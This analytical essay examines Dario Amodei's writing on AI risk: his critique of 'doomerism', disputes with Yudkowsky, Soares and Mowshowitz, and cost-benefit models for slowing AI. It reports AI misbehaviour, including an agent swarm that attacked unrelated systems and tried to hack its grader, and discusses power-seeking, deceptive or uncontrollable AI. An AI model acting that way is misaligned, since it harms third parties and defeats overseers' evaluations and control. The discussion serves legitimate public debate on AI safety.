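Another difficulty is that, as Amodei says in his footnotes, the public seems very concerned about AI risk, unlike policymakers. If lurid social media posts had caused the backlash, one would expect them to put off the people who read social media. Instead, officials are the most indifferent, and they are also the people that companies lobby. This doesn't refute Amodei, since politicians may be more afraid of sounding odd, but it fits Mowshowitz's explanation at least as well as his.

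Blunt language doesn't always repel people, either. 80,000 Hours' *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026) notes that the Yudkowsky and Soares book was a New York Times bestseller, with cover praise from Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve. The book came out in September 2025, when, by Amodei's own dating, the political mood had already turned. But people who buy such a book are not typical, and strong sales don't show that it changed any votes.

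The sensational voices were real and probably contributed to the backlash, which was also real, but Amodei doesn't show that they were its main cause. He relies on the same claim when he argues for limited laws, where he says the attitude that no action is too extreme "simply leads to backlash". That argument is weaker if lobbyists would have fought any law, though his other reasons for caution, such as the risk of bad regulation, remain.

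### Can believing in doom bring it about?

Amodei doesn't explain why he calls the belief self-fulfilling. The usual reasoning is that people who think nothing can help will do nothing, which makes disaster more likely. In the invented example used earlier, the chance of disaster is 5% with strong precautions and 45% without. If everyone decided that precautions were useless and dropped them, the chance would rise from 25% to 45%, so the belief would do real harm but wouldn't make disaster inevitable.

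Stewart accepts this reasoning but denies that it describes anyone he works with. In Shapira's interview *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*, he says that if he thought doom inevitable, he would relax and do nothing about it. The peak-oil author's defender made the same point in 2005. Stewart adds that making AI safe is a technical problem, and that believing it is already solved does not solve it.

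Some of the people Amodei may have in mind have become gloomier. Wong (2025), in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, described them as tilting toward "a sort of fatalism" and quoted Soares saying "We've run out of time" to put sufficient technical safeguards in place. But Soares had concluded that he should raise the alarm. A few weeks later, he and Yudkowsky published their book, which asks people not to build superhuman AI at all.

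The charge of self-fulfilling belief also applies to Amodei. Near the end of the risk essay he writes that stopping or even substantially slowing AI is "fundamentally untenable", because other companies and then authoritarian countries would carry on. If every company and government believes that, none of them will try to slow down. Amodei has a better argument for his belief than a fatalist has, since he can point to the money at stake and the lack of any way to enforce an agreement, but his belief could still help to make itself true.

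Talk of doom could also fulfill itself by influencing how AI models behave. Companies train their models on huge amounts of text, including many stories about machines that rebel. Amodei worries that a model could pick up expectations about its own behavior from these stories and act accordingly, though he offers this only as one of several ways training could go wrong and doesn't connect it to doomerism. If he is right, even a calm, well-argued book about AI takeover might do some harm, and so might his own essay.

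### From a complaint about tone to an argument

So far "doomerism" has meant fatalism or a preaching manner. Amodei also connects it with a specific claim in the essay's section on "autonomy risks", his term for the danger that AI systems pursue their own ends against human wishes. The claim, "held by many who adopt the doomerism I described above", is that the way companies train powerful AI will inevitably lead it to seek power or deceive people.

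He then sets out the case for that claim. Developers train a model on many different tasks, such as writing an app or designing a drug, and having more power helps with nearly all of them. The model may therefore learn a general habit of seeking power, or of reasoning its way to power whatever its task. It would then also seek power when people use it in the real world, at their expense.

Amodei objects that this "vague conceptual argument" rests on hidden assumptions and that its supporters mistake it for definitive proof. He adds that people who don't build AI every day badly underestimate how often clean-sounding stories turn out wrong.

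Amodei is replying to a real argument, but he has changed what he means by "doomer." He first uses the word for people who are sensational and quasi-religious, then for people who hold a technical hypothesis. Nothing about the hypothesis is religious, and people can believe or reject it in either a measured or a sensational tone. Amodei does argue against it, so he isn't dismissing it on tone alone, but he has already led readers to associate it with sensationalism and religion.

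### What Yudkowsky and Soares claim

The best-known people who hold something like this view say doom will follow if somebody builds artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, not that it is inevitable. Lawfare quotes the book's prediction that everyone will die if any group builds it "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like today's understanding of AI. Soares gave the same conditions when asked on the podcast Clearer Thinking whether superhuman AI would kill everyone. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die* also quotes the book's statement that "the situation is not hopeless".

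Readers often drop the conditions, and Amodei wasn't alone in taking the argument to mean that catastrophe is "inevitable". The New Statesman's reviewer says Yudkowsky rejects the possibility that AI could ever be aligned. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, summarizes the book as saying that superintelligent AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within the next decade.

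Stewart's own figures show the difference the conditions make. He puts the chance of disaster above 90% if someone builds superintelligence with current methods, but between 60% and 90% overall. When Shapira pressed him for one number, he said 75%. He explained that most of his optimism "comes from maybe we won't do that". Suppose that his figure for current methods is 95%, and that this is the only way to disaster. Then the chance that people go ahead is

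0.75 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 79%,

which leaves about one chance in five that they hold off or find a better method. That is a bleak forecast from someone who still sees something worth doing.

In Amodei's defense, a conditional claim comes close to an unconditional one when people expect the condition to hold. Yudkowsky has put the odds of catastrophe at 99.5% and Soares above 95%. If companies are racing to build superhuman AI and few governments show any sign of stopping them, a listener may reasonably take the warning to mean that catastrophe is coming. Besides rejecting inevitability, Amodei disputes that misalignment is even "probable, from first principles", and Yudkowsky and Soares plainly think it is probable.

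Amodei and his opponents each seemed fatalistic to the other. Yudkowsky and Soares think that disaster is nearly certain once someone builds superintelligence, but that people can still choose not to build it. In January 2026 Amodei thought that building it could hardly be stopped and "was probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor", but that careful work could prevent the disaster.

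### Yudkowsky's complaint of a straw man

Amodei's main example of a hidden assumption is that AI models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and pursue it in a "clean, consequentialist manner", choosing actions purely by their results. Yudkowsky, in a reply that Mowshowitz quotes, called this a misunderstanding. People in his camp often talk about a "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. He wrote that they chose one goal because it is easier to explain, and that an AI with a hundred goals would give the same result.

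Suppose an AI scores 1 point for each paperclip and 2 for each staple, and either takes one unit of steel. If it strictly maximizes its score, it will make only staples. If each extra staple were worth less than the one before, it would make some of both, but it would still use up all the steel, and more steel would still raise its score. Adding goals therefore doesn't make the AI any safer for people who need steel for something else.

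So Yudkowsky is right that the number of goals hardly matters. But his example depends on the AI being a strict maximizer, which is the other half of Amodei's sentence and the half his evidence concerns. Amodei says that Anthropic's researchers have found models to be far more psychologically complicated than that. Models pick up a wide range of humanlike "personas" from the text they train on. Later training selects among these and can teach a model how to go about a task as well as what to aim for. Such a model might recognize that seizing a data center would help it finish some software and still not be tempted, much as most people who need money aren't tempted to rob a bank.

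Mowshowitz thinks this complexity is a way of coping with limited ability and will disappear as AI gets stronger. He adds that a system guided by virtues or by rules would also find power useful. In Shapira's analogy, an AI's personality is a car's steering wheel, and its ability to work out which plans succeed is the engine. He argues that every company is building a more powerful engine, and that an AI able to do superhuman work will know which ruthless plans would succeed, however pleasant its character.

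The disagreement is therefore about whether much stronger systems will resemble the ones Amodei has studied. His experience is relevant, but less so than he suggests, because nobody has yet worked daily with those stronger systems. Stewart also thinks it strange to fault an argument for not being proof. A 10% chance of catastrophe would justify great effort, and an argument can support that estimate without proof.

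Amodei accepts a "more moderate" version of the pessimistic argument, in which models develop many kinds of strange behavior, some of it persistent and destructive. He says no single story has to be right, because the combination of intelligence, agency, coherence and poor controllability is "a recipe for existential danger". This is a serious concession, and it suggests that he does not simply dismiss the danger.

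The straw man charge holds best on two points. Amodei presents his opponents as believing in inevitable doom when the prominent ones don't, and he doesn't name them, so readers can't check. Shapira thinks he should have known better, since he had long conversations with Yudkowsky and others at MIRI in 2014. But *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), which names and quotes Yudkowsky and Soares, also finds a mass of vague theory, with parables in place of evidence. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu aren't neutral either, since they run a company that works on automating labor and open by saying that critics think their work will destroy the world. Still, the complaint about theory doesn't depend on misreading the word "inevitable".

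### False balance

Mowshowitz's main objection is that Amodei presents himself as the sensible middle between people who are too worried and people who aren't worried enough. He calls this "asymmetric bothsidesism" because he thinks the facts heavily favor one side. In his summary, Amodei's essay argues that AI might kill everyone, but that people should be careful not to take that too seriously, say it too plainly, or ask for too much sacrifice.

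Mowshowitz points to a Twitter summary with 3 million views that cast Amodei as the reasonable one between two extremes. The UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* describes him as presenting himself as "the adult in the room" between doomsday prophets and reckless accelerationists. The reviewer was unconvinced and wondered whether Amodei was a visionary or "a sophisticated apologist for the inevitable".

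Amodei's position isn't wrong just because it's a middle one, and he gives arguments for it. Mowshowitz's more useful objection is to a penalty on plain speech. If saying "everyone could die" marks a person as quasi-religious, then people who believe it must either soften it or lose their audience. He thinks that Amodei softens it himself. Mowshowitz writes that "autonomy risks" sounds nice and civilized, and gives anyone who doesn't want to listen an easy way out. He says that at some point, people who speak with restraint aren't heard at all.

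The essay is blunter than that suggests. Amodei writes of AI systems that might decide to exterminate humanity, and says that a national security adviser would call the situation perhaps the most serious threat "we've faced in a century, possibly ever". Someone who reads only the headings could miss this, because the section on autonomy risks has a heading that jokes about the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

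Stewart also notices that although Amodei warns that talk of AI risk provokes a backlash, his calling worried people quasi-religious gives the people behind that backlash a respectable phrase to use. An official who wants to ignore a warning can now quote the head of a leading AI company. Amodei's opponents in Washington then apply the same label to him, since they don't distinguish between his sort of concern and Yudkowsky's.

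### Does he keep his own rule?

Amodei's own writing in the risk essay is often close to the religious language he warns against. In the opening paragraph he calls the arrival of powerful AI "a rite of passage" that humanity can't avoid and that will show what kind of species humans are. In the closing section, "Humanity's test", he imagines the same story on thousands of worlds, where a species learns to use tools, survives industry and nuclear weapons, and then "learns how to shape sand into machines that think". The species will either build the beautiful society of the benefits essay or "succumb to slavery and destruction", depending on its character, which he calls "our spirit and our soul".

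Amodei's essay tells a story of trial and judgment that could end in paradise or ruin. It also opens with science fiction, a scene from the film of Carl Sagan's *Contact*, as Mowshowitz pointed out. Mowshowitz thought it "pretty rich" for the head of a company named Anthropic to complain that other people sound religious. One section is called "Black seas of infinity", a phrase from Lovecraft's "The Call of Cthulhu". The New Statesman compared Yudkowsky's superintelligence to the monster in that story.

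Amodei breaks his own rule against religious language in his wording, but mostly keeps to it in his thinking. Unlike a prophet, who announces what will happen, he repeatedly says he might be wrong. Between his mentions of a rite of passage and the soul, he writes thousands of words about chip exports, classifiers that block help with bioweapons, and disclosure laws. His argument would stand without the grand phrases.

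That is a fair defense, but Yudkowsky and Soares can use it too. Their story about Sable accompanies an argument about training methods, and readers can judge the argument separately from the story.

### Religion in both halves

Some critics think the religious element is more than a matter of phrasing and is present in Amodei's promises as well as his warnings. In June 2026 Kate Aronoff responded to his policy essay in a New Republic article, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He's Building a God*. She saw the promised benefits and the threat to humanity as parts of a single claim to special importance. She describes Amodei as a chief executive like any other, who wants to write his own rules and uses talk of godlike products to pose as the only person who understands them. She calls the benefits ill-defined, which is unfair, since Amodei had written a whole essay on them. But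 her point about power doesn't depend on that criticism, and it would hold even if he were entirely sincere.

In *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) looks at where the ideas came from. Torres uses the acronym TESCREAL for a group of overlapping movements, including transhumanism, rationalism and effective altruism, and thinks they drive an effort to build a "Digital God". The article quotes a November 2026 New York Times profile, which says Amodei spent an evening at Princeton in 2007 telling a friend about *The Singularity Is Near*, in which the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicts that accelerating technology will irreversibly transform human life. According to Torres, the profile also says that Kurzweil and Yudkowsky both shaped Amodei's outlook, and that he has long worried that the Singularity could go wrong.

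Torres also quotes an earlier book by Kurzweil, which says that a planet nearing its pivotal century of computing "has a better than even chance of making it through". Amodei's passage about thousands of worlds is very similar, including the odds, which he calls "good". So his hope and his fear do seem to come from the same source. This may explain why he finds it natural to write about both, and why he sometimes uses the same elevated tone for each.

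Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, had noticed the pattern long before. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), he argued that popular writers on robotics and AI, including Kurzweil, had taken over the categories of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing. They describe a flawed present world, a transformed world to come, and new bodies or minds for the people who enter it. Geraci was writing mainly about promises, and on his reading the hope of escaping disease and death through machines can be called religious at least as fairly as the fear that machines will kill everyone. Amodei concedes something like this in his footnote about salvation and doom, although his own promise of a doubled lifespan is one of the more obvious examples of such hope.

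### Whether a religious tone says anything about truth

A belief can resemble a religious one and still be true. In *Conversation among Cade Metz Michael Vassar Jessica Taylor*, on LessWrong, one participant tells Metz, a New York Times reporter, that the analogy between religion and belief in the Singularity doesn't explain what is going on in believers' heads. Believers have reasons, and anyone who wants to know whether they are right has to look at those reasons.

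Critics argue more persuasively that if predictions of apocalypse have always failed, a new one deserves little trust. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists ways industrial technology was supposed to end civilization but has not, including nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming. Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse*, from the Social Science Research Council, sets AI doom beside a list of dates on which people expected the world to end.

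The record of failed prophecies is weaker evidence than it looks. People can only compile such a list in a world that has survived, so it would contain no extinctions whether the past risks were tiny or large. Some of the dangers may also have been real but reduced by the warnings, and the list doesn't distinguish those warnings from foolish ones. Governments, for example, negotiated limits on nuclear weapons partly because people were frightened of them.

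Tone can still count as evidence, but only as far as false alarms attract it more than true ones do. Suppose a listener starts with a 25% chance that a warning is right, which is odds of 1 to 3. Suppose also, to invent some figures, that people use apocalyptic language in 80% of false alarms about the end of the world and in 60% of true ones. Then the odds become

1/3 × 0.6/0.8 = 1/4,

or a 20% chance. The listener should be slightly more doubtful. A much larger discount would make sense only if people facing a genuine threat to humanity usually managed to discuss it without sounding apocalyptic, and that seems unlikely. The same small discount applies to promises of paradise.

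A belief about AI risk is better judged by whether its holder would accept being wrong than by its tone. Barnett and colleagues criticize Yudkowsky and Soares on this point, arguing that they offer no theory that data could refute. Amodei does better in principle, because he says the search for evidence of danger must be honest enough to find a lack of danger too. But in the risk essay he doesn't say what finding would persuade him that the danger was small, or what finding would be strong enough to justify the tougher laws he thinks may one day be necessary.

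## How the benefits enter his argument for slowing down

In January 2026 Amodei wanted stronger evidence of danger before governments did anything drastic. By September he thought he had enough evidence to ask every leading AI company to slow down, but even then he began with the cures AI could bring.

### Two openings about medicine

Amodei starts *We Must Pace the Frontier* by explaining that he has worked on AI for twelve years because it could greatly improve human life. He writes that it could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, speed up economic growth and revive democracy. He adds that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and that he himself survived an early-stage cancer that nobody could have treated fifty years ago. He turns to the risks in the second paragraph and calls for slowing down in the fourth.

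Amodei had told his father's story before, during a public quarrel with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*, reported that Amodei's father died in 2006 and that the cure rate for his illness rose from 50% to about 95% three or four years later.

Part 2, published on November 30, follows much the same order. Amodei begins with his early work as a biologist, mentions diseases that had affected him and his family, and discusses the risks only after the benefits.

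The promise has become bolder since 2024. In the benefits essay, he counted the 5 to 10 years from the arrival of powerful AI, but in September 2026 he counted them from the present.

Amodei begins an essay about slowing down with his father's death, which is an odd choice. His father might have lived if research had moved a few years faster, so a reader with a sick parent may conclude that AI companies should hurry. But the story does show that Amodei knows the harm a delay can do.

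### What the benefits do in the argument

The benefits explain why he builds AI at all. In Part 2 he writes that the lack of easy answers about risk made the "haunting question" of whether to work in the field more urgent. Part of his answer was that careful developers could lower the risk, and the hoped-for cures made the work worth attempting. This motive is believable and may reassure readers who suspect him of disliking technology, but it isn't evidence of how large the danger is.

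The benefits also give him a reason for caution. He defines pacing as building AI at a rate that aims at safety "while still achieving its benefits", and a catastrophe would destroy the cures too. In his June essay, he argues that governments should be stricter with AI models but quicker to approve the drugs AI helps discover. He says a drug candidate typically takes 7 to 8 years to get through the American or European approval system, and suggests, for example, that regulators prepare to accept AI predictions in place of some animal tests. If reforms like these saved patients a year or two, they could make up for a year or two of slower AI.

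Third, Amodei uses the benefits as a reason not to pause. In Part 2 he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because democracies must not let authoritarian states build it first, because the benefits are great, and because he believes companies can build it safely. Only the point about authoritarian states has much to do with feasibility. The benefits are a good argument for building AI eventually, but a pause would only delay them. Amodei's own plan would delay them too, though probably by less.

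He adds in parentheses that if Anthropic stopped believing safe AI was possible, it would stop building AI. So he doesn't think the benefits could justify building AI that couldn't be made safe, and his case against a pause depends mainly on his belief that companies can build AI safely.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at MIRI quote Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance of catastrophe but reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, since the nuclear industry guards against risks hundreds of times less likely. They want the United States and China to lead a halt to large-scale AI training, possibly for decades. People could keep using today's safe applications, but Scher and colleagues admit that the halt would sacrifice the benefits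 of stronger systems.

### From "untenable" to "we must slow"

In January, Amodei had called even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable", because others would carry on. Mowshowitz took this as a commitment to racing that ruled out doing very much.

Amodei had considered a "slight moderation" in pace possible if democracies denied authoritarian states the chips to build powerful AI. That would give the democracies a few years' lead, which they could use to build it more carefully. He had also allowed for much stronger action if evidence of an imminent, concrete danger turned up.

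By June he thought the risks were "clearly here". His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had shown how much damage AI could do to computer security. He asked for binding rules but said governments shouldn't act prematurely. He said more aggressive measures might be necessary once AI systems looked less like airplanes and more like nuclear materials that someone could turn into weapons.

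Three months later he asked for the slowdown and gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing far faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly good at building the next generation of AI. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and Amodei feared that it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems.

The other reason was what he calls the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. Hugging Face is a site where developers share AI models. A swarm of AI agents, without being asked, attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and the swarm tried to hack the "grader" that judged its performance. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. But Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network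 of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He says milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

This is roughly the kind of evidence he had asked for in January, since it includes a real event and a danger he expects within a year. But both reasons only make slowing down more desirable, and his objection in January was that it couldn't be done. He had less evidence that it had become feasible. He could point to a new hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and to a White House accord that encouraged companies to let in outside evaluators. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei also argued in Part 2 that the United States has other ways to restrain China and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions.

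The change is also smaller than the two statements suggest. Amodei says pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress, and in November he still thought a pause infeasible. In September he hoped to gain "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability. That is more than a slight moderation, but whether it counts as the substantial slowing he had ruled out depends partly on what one means by substantial.

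Amodei denies that he should have asked for a slowdown sooner. He writes that the 2023 proposals for a pause "made little sense" because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. The models of that period couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them for alignment problems would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models.

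That answer holds up well for researchers but less well for governments, which could have used the time to prepare. In June, Amodei compared legislators to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello, and worried that their early steps were at least a year behind the technology. But he also argued that laws written in 2023 or 2024 might have missed the real risks, because nobody yet knew what form those risks would take.

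### Dice and percentages

Amodei rejects the picture of "grim cosmic dice" because he thinks the right choices can make the risk "very small". He writes in Part 2 that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its makers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

Yet the percentages he has given in interviews sound like the odds on a roll of dice. Newcomer's *AI Kills Us All (with Daniel H. Wilson)* reported on October 17, 2023, that he put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilization as a whole at 10% to 25%. He probably said it in The Logan Bartlett Show's *Dario Amodei’s (CEO, Anthropic) AI Predictions Through 2030*, an interview released on October 6 that has a chapter on the probability of AI catastrophe. According to Axios, he gave the single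 figure of 25% at a conference in Washington on September 17, 2025. When Axios gave 10–25% as his estimate in September 2026, the range was nearly three years old. Neither figure is necessarily his estimate of the chance of extinction.

The percentages don't contradict his remark about dice, because a forecast can include a guess about what people will choose. But the percentages and the remark together imply that he seriously doubts people will choose well. If the right choices would cut the risk to 1%, an overall risk of 25% would require at least a 24% chance that people choose wrongly, even if wrong choices always ended in disaster. If wrong choices led to disaster only half the time, that chance would have to be about 49% (0.51 × 1% + 0.49 × 50% ≈ 25%). His 25% would then be mostly a judgment about companies and governments. He gave that figure 14 months before Part 2, however, and may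 have changed his mind.

The public had just learned of such estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe when the first pacing essay appeared. Axios reported on September 9, 2026, that a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had drawn over 110 million views. Coxon accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him and said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Axios compared the estimates to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

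Amodei could reply that engineers can fix a faulty design but can't change the odds of a dice roll. But passengers would then want Boeing to fix the design before they flew. If careful work can make AI's risk very small, that is also a reason to wait until the work is done.

### What a year of delay costs

How long to wait depends on what the wait achieves and what it costs. A simple formula, used here with invented numbers, shows how the two compare. Let *b* be the value of one year of AI's benefits, *H* the number of years the benefits would last, and *W* the value of what the world already has and could lose in a catastrophe. Slowing down by *T* years cuts the chance of catastrophe by *r*. The gain is *r* times everything a catastrophe would destroy, and the cost is *T* years of benefits. So slowing down pays if

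r(bH + W) > Tb.

Suppose a one-year delay (T = 1) cuts the risk by two percentage points (r = 0.02), and the benefits would last 40 years (H = 40).

| Value of the existing world (W) | Gain from the delay | Cost of the delay | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years of AI's benefits (100b) | 0.02 × 140b = 2.8b | b | Yes |
| 10 years of AI's benefits (10b) | 0.02 × 50b = 1.0b | b | Breaks even |
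| 5 years of AI's benefits (5b) | 0.02 × 45b = 0.9b | b | No |

The existing world can be the same in all three rows, with only the expected benefits of AI changing. Someone who expects AI to add modestly to a good world is in the top row and should slow down, while someone who expects enormous benefits is in the bottom row and should press on. A larger yearly benefit can therefore weaken the case for delay, which is awkward for Amodei because he introduces his call to slow down with a list of AI's great benefits.

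The case for delay is stronger if the benefits last longer. If they lasted 60 years, the gain would be at least 0.02 × 60b = 1.2b, and a year's delay would be justified however little the existing world was worth. With these numbers, that holds whenever the benefits last more than 50 years. Amodei's own forecast is that AI will pack 50 to 100 years of medical progress into 5 to 10, in which case ordinary science would need roughly another 45 to 90 years to catch up, a range that includes the 50-year threshold. If AI also brought things that ordinary science never would, the benefits would last longer still.

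The formula slightly overstates the loss from delay, because it treats the benefits as certain to arrive if nobody slows down. If the chance of catastrophe is 25% now and 23% after a year's wait, the expected loss from waiting is only 0.77b, and the delay is worthwhile even in the bottom row. The more dangerous AI is to begin with, the smaller this loss is.

It is also unfair to patients, because it counts a year's delay as the loss of one year of benefits. A person who dies during that year loses all of them, as Amodei's father did when he died a few years before a cure for his illness.

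### Bostrom's surgery and Jones's wager

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the current death toll central to his argument. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and he hopes superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, rather than to Russian roulette. It cites Amodei's benefits essay among its sources on the medical promise of AI.

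His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left to live. If medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, that would become about 1,400 years. Launching now then gives people longer lives on average as long as the risk of killing everyone is below

1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

Amodei's more modest promise, a lifespan of 150 years, would still give a high threshold. A 33-year-old would have 117 years left instead of 40, so by the same rule the acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/117, or about 66%. Amodei's highest estimate of the risk is 25%.

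But hardly anyone in this debate wants superintelligence never to exist, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while safety improves. In an invented example, someone with 40 years left, who faces the same risk of dying each year, has about a 1 in 40 chance of dying in the next one. If a year's delay cuts the risk of catastrophe from 25% to 23%, that person's chance of reaching the good future rises from 75% to about 75.1% (0.975 × 77%). The delay does almost nothing for people alive today, though it would clearly help their descendants.

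Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually short, at less than ten years. Waiting helps most when safety research makes slow but steady progress. If progress is fast, a short wait is enough, and if there is almost none, waiting achieves little. He therefore often recommends moving quickly until the technology is nearly ready, then pausing briefly before full deployment. This is close to Amodei's reason for slowing down in 2026 rather than 2023. In Bostrom's model, making life after AI better shortens the ideal delay only up to a point, so promises of ever greater benefits would soon stop making a difference.

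The result depends heavily on counting only people who already exist. In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue this way of counting was correct, or the one he would endorse all things considered. He showed in 2003 that if future generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they make extinction less likely.

In February 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark summarized the paper in *Import AI 445* (Clark 2026), under a headline that said superintelligence could save lives, "so we should go for it". He added that slowing down might make sense at the very end, but was risky. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström considers this sort of reasoning accelerationism. In *Full speed ahead*, he called that position abhorrent in the circumstances and criticized a recent text by Amodei alongside Bostrom's paper.

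The economist Charles Jones gets much more cautious answers, at least when AI's benefits are money. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he supposes that AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Americans value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year, so the risk is as bad for them as losing 0.01 × 6 = 6% of their consumption. The 10% gain is larger, so they should go on using AI. As they get richer, they value life more relative to extra consumption, and they should stop when a year of life is worth ten times what they consume in a year.

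When that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its appeal:

- If it does so slowly, people should run the AI for 40 years. They would become 55 times richer and accept a total extinction risk of about one in three.
- Under a more cautious but equally standard assumption, they should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and have accepted a risk of about 4%.
- If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should stop at once under either assumption, because the cost is 12% and the gain only 10%.

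Jones acknowledges that he made up the yearly risks in his models. The results change if AI also lengthens lives. Extra money matters less and less to the rich, but extra years of life are "in the same units" as the deaths AI might cause, so large risks can become acceptable. Amodei opens with cures, the benefits that best justify taking risks in Jones's model. Amodei's economic case for slowing down would be stronger if he promised only wealth.

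Models like these are easy to get wrong. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, extended Jones's model to find the best length for a pause. A year later he reported an error in his program and said that, with the code corrected, a pause was optimal in some of the cases.

Neither Bostrom nor Jones can say how much a year of slower progress would reduce the risk, which matters more than almost anything else in these calculations. Amodei says only that an extra year or two could "greatly reduce" it.

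### Mowshowitz: he asserts that AI will turn out well

On December 2, 2026, Mowshowitz wrote that the most frustrating thing about Amodei's essays is that "he feels obligated to open with stories about AI's great potential". Amodei tells readers that AI will turn out great if everyone does their jobs, but Mowshowitz thinks Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

Mowshowitz calls the belief behind Amodei's argument the "operational excellence" theory of alignment, the idea that competent work and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level. He thinks Amodei has to believe it because nothing else could justify Anthropic's strategy of building the most advanced AI to set an example for its rivals. If the best example Anthropic can set is still far from safe enough, it is speeding up the race with little benefit.

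He also grants that the theory is partly true. Careless developers could make the risks much worse, and safeguards do solve most of the problems with today's systems.

Amodei does give some grounds. He names the choices that affect the risk, such as how developers test a model before release. He expects well-built AI systems to be among the best defenses against badly built ones. He also says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead to do what its mission required, and he sees the company's record as support for the overall strategy.

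These grounds show that the risk depends on what people do, but not that it would be very small if people did everything right. Good surgeons lose fewer patients than bad ones, but some operations are dangerous whoever performs them, and Amodei needs a reason to think that building superintelligence isn't like that. The record he cites comes from much weaker systems, and in September he had reported misbehavior at Anthropic too. Hubinger's remark that the company had no plan for controlling superintelligence also weakens his case, although someone may still find one.

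### Lifland: the slowdown is too short

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts how AI will develop, accepts that people can make the risk very small but thinks it would take much longer. He doesn't believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, published on December 1, Lifland (2026) argues that the slowdown would have to last many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States would probably need an international agreement.

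He would pause research that makes AI more capable as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

Lifland admits that Amodei never explicitly says an American slowdown would be enough. He infers that Amodei thinks so from how seldom Part 2 mentions international coordination. The inference is a little harsh, because Amodei made coordination with authoritarian governments the third step of his September plan and referred back to it in November. But Amodei also expects that coordination to be difficult, and he doesn't make the American slowdown depend on it.

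Lifland's estimates of how much time the proposals would gain are harder to answer. In Part 2, Amodei suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Lifland's group modeled this, generously assuming that the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. In their model, AI would fully automate AI research about 2 months later than otherwise, and nearly all white-collar work about 3.5 to 5 months later. Anthropic has said it will try a 14-day wait, which would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four if the company kept it up. Delaying one large training run by six weeks would gain only two or three days. These are the middle values of very uncertain forecasts.

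In September Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would give him less than half a year, though he wants an agency to be able to extend it substantially, and it is only one of his proposals.

Under the formula, whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much risk it removes per year. A one-year delay that cuts the risk by 2 points and a ten-year delay that cuts it by 20 are equally worthwhile, because the longer delay removes ten times as much risk and gives up ten times as much benefit. If safety research keeps reducing the risk at that rate, the benefits give Amodei no more reason to reject Lifland's long slowdown than his own short one.

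## Is a seller believed when he warns about his product?

Most people can't check how dangerous the next AI models will be, or how much risk a year's delay would remove, so they have to decide how far to trust the people who tell them. Amodei is one of those people, and he runs a company that sells the technology. Psychologists have studied speakers with something to gain or lose since at least the 1940s, though on much smaller questions than human survival.

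### How listeners weigh a speaker's motives

People who hear an opinion often wonder why the speaker is giving it. If he stands to gain, they can explain his words without supposing that he is right. If speaking goes against his interests, the most likely explanation is that what he says is true. Wood (1978), in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*, takes both ideas from the psychologist Harold Kelley, who called them discounting and augmentation.

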